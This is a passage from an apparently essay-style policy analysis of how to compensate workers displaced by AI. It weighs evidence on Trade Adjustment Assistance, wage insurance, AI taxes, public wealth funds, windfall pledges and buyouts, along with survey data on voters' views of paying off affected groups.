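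Few of the people hurt by imports received anything from the programme. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in the regions most exposed to Chinese imports, disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much per person as payments from the programme. Many of those receiving disability payments had presumably lost work because of trade. In *Buy-in for Buyouts* (2023), Arel-Bundock and Pelc describe the programme and its European counterpart as often underfunded and underused, and cite research that blames low take-up in such schemes on stigma and poor information.

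Studies of those who did take part disagree. A government-funded evaluation published in 2012 found that participants were still earning less than similar unemployed people four years later, partly because they had spent so long in training. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compares workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to stricter ones. The two groups otherwise had much the same prospects, so the comparison is fairer. Approval raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded to nothing by the end.

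The programme also had a small wage insurance scheme for workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for two years, up to $10,000 in all. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the extra tax they paid covered the scheme's cost.

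Congress let the power to admit new groups of workers to the programme lapse on 1 July 2022 because members disagreed about a wider trade bill, not because they had decided that the programme had failed. Attempts to restore that power have stalled. An AI fund that needed renewing every few years could end the same way.

### Who would pay, and what would hold them to it

| Proposal | Who pays | Who qualifies | What triggers payment | What stops the payer backing out |
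|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use or profits | AI companies, and customers through prices | Whoever the law names | Sales or profits | Only the law itself |
| Public wealth fund | Government, or companies that give it shares | Usually every citizen | The fund's yearly return | The fund owns its assets |
| Windfall pledge | The developer | Whoever the company or its foundation chooses | Profits above a threshold | A contract or charter, if somebody can enforce it |
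| Wage insurance | Taxpayers, or employers through a premium | Workers who take a lower-paid job | The first lower wage | The law, and short payment periods |
| Direct buyout | Government or employer | Named workers | Signing the agreement | Money paid at signing |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in May 2025 that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from AI use could go to the government for redistribution. If AI services sold for $200 billion a year, that would raise $6 billion, or $6,000 for each of a million displaced workers, which is a tenth of a claims handler's salary. A tax on profits would raise less at first, because developers are spending heavily.

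Another approach is to remove the tax system's bias towards machines. An American employer pays $4,590 in payroll tax on a $60,000 salary and no payroll tax on software that does the same job. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders and his colleagues on the Senate labour committee called for a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. Such a tax would apply to the insurer in the earlier example as well as the developer, but somebody would have to decide whether software had replaced a worker or only helped one.

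A public wealth fund avoids that question by paying everybody. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that large companies should pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares, and that the government should distribute the proceeds to adult citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) also recommends a public wealth fund but doesn't specify how much AI companies should contribute. A fund that paid each citizen $1,000 a year would give the displaced claims handler no more than her former boss and leave her $59,000 short.

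Alaska's oil fund shows how far the law can protect such a fund. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the yearly dividend depends on politicians. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The dividend's insecurity is much what Acemoglu would predict for a promise that a state makes to its own citizens.

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers pledge in advance to give away a rising share of any extraordinary profits. In one version, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, and 1 per cent of the next slice. World output is roughly $110 trillion, so a company that earned $150 billion would owe 1 per cent of $40 billion, or $400 million. Very few companies have ever earned $150 billion in a year, and most of the displacement could happen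 before an AI developer does. The pledge is easy to win because a company that expects never to earn so much gives up nothing by signing, but it is of little use to workers who lose their jobs in the meantime.

OpenAI has already changed a promise of this type. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. When it restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. The stake may well end up worth more than the old promise. The attorneys general of two states reviewed the change, but the people who might have benefited from the cap had no say.

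Wage insurance has the best evidence behind it. A claims handler who moves from a $60,000 job to a $40,000 one would get $10,000 a year if the scheme paid half the gap. Payments last a couple of years, so each worker is exposed to only one or two changes of government. The scheme does nothing for people who find no job, and it would cost far more if wages fell across many trades at once. Anthropic's policy proposals of October 2025 included a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for automation, alongside taxes on AI use and public stakes in AI companies. OpenAI's 2026 paper suggests that extra benefits, including wage insurance, should start automatically when measures of displacement pass a set level. The help would then start without new legislation, and a legislature would have to act to stop it.

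A buyout pays people to accept a change. When Canada signed a free trade agreement with the United States in 1988, it paid wine growers $8,100 an acre to pull out poor vines, and more than 70 per cent of vineyards in British Columbia accepted. Growers who had pulled out their vines and been paid were safe from a change of government. But coal workers in Alberta were not. The province promised in 2016 to use a carbon tax to top up their income to 75 per cent of their old pay. Voters then chose a new government, which abolished the tax and left the workers unsure whether they would be paid, according to Arel-Bundock and Pelc. Ontario, which closed its last coal plant in 2014, kept its promise to its coal workers.

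### What voters think of paying people off

Arel-Bundock and Pelc ran three online surveys of 2,000 American adults each. In the first, people read about a plan to close coal power plants and a plan to let the tax authority fill in people's returns. An interest group was blocking each reform, and the government could end its resistance by paying $80 billion for the coal plan or $10 billion for the tax plan. The wording varied at random. Some people read that the money would go to the industry, others read that it would go to its workers, and some also read an argument against paying.

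Among those who took a side, 61 per cent supported the coal buyout and just over half supported the tax software buyout. Offering the money to coal workers raised support by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. *Mass Attitudes Towards Public Buyouts of Vested Interest Groups* (2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that 74 per cent backed paying coal workers. For tax software, support was 44 per cent when the money would go to the companies and 54 per cent when it would go to their employees.

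Economists worry that buying out one group teaches others to obstruct the next reform. Reading that argument lowered support for the coal buyout but had no measurable effect on support for the tax buyout. The top-ranked reason against a buyout in a later survey was that industries that do harm or block useful reforms don't deserve public money. Some people rejected the whole idea of paying for obsolete work, and one asked whether anyone had compensated "those people who sold horses, made carriages" when cars arrived.

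These results leave displaced workers in an awkward position. Voters can't accuse call-centre agents of obstruction, because they have blocked nothing, but the agents also can't insist on payment. Dockworkers can insist, but they are open to the charge of obstruction, which people ranked highest. The comment about carriages applies to both groups. The surveys did not mention AI, and people who fear for their own jobs may judge a buyout differently from people thinking about coal.

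The last survey asked about a deal in which the coal industry closed its plants in return for payments over five years, and a new government stopped paying after two. Among those with an opinion, 43 per cent approved of breaking the promise, as did 50 per cent in the tax version. People who most wanted the coal plants closed were also the most willing to stop paying. The fund in the example of 100 voters fails for the same reason. Arel-Bundock and Pelc recommend larger payments at the start. With AI there is another reason to do this, because nobody can switch the old call centre back on if the money stops.

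### Should the cause of a job loss matter?

Three bookkeepers lose their jobs in the same month. One's employer bought an AI system, another's firm lost its customers to a rival that uses AI, and the third's firm went bankrupt in a recession. They all have the same rent to pay, but a fund for AI displacement would certainly pay the first, probably miss the second and turn away the third. Many economists conclude that governments should insure people against job loss, whatever the cause.

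Finding the cause of a layoff is also expensive, and employers can misreport it. They may blame AI to look modern, or deny its role to avoid a tax. In March 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a reason. Hardly any ticked it in the first year, so a fund that relied on employers' statements would have paid almost nobody.

One good reply to the argument about fairness is that workers' compensation already treats people with the same injury differently. It covers a leg broken at work but not one broken at home, because the employer creates the risk at work and can be made to pay for it. Another is that AI has identifiable winners, whereas nobody profits from a recession as directly. A critic can answer that an employer who provides an unsafe machine wrongs a worker but a cheaper competitor doesn't, and the law has always made that distinction.

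The economist John Hicks made a more practical argument in 1939, which Arel-Bundock and Pelc quote. He argued that reformers had so often failed to compensate the losers that progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" and given sound policy a bad name. General benefits could in principle prevent this, but American unemployment insurance usually lasts 26 weeks or less and replaces less than half of a typical wage. A generous general scheme may take a long time to arrive, and a tax on AI is easier to pass if voters can see what it is for.

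The two positions are closer than they look, because a tax on AI could fund payments without limiting them to people who lost their jobs to AI. The money could finance wage insurance for anyone who loses a job, and all three bookkeepers would qualify. If that cost too much, the scheme could cover everyone who lost a job in a trade where employment was falling quickly, without asking why each person was dismissed. Some people would be paid for losses that AI did not cause, but that would cost less than investigating every case. Officials would have to set the threshold carefully. Call centres have shrunk by only 5.3 per cent in almost three years, so a scheme triggered by sudden collapses would not have covered them, and one triggered by layoffs would not have covered the people they stopped hiring.
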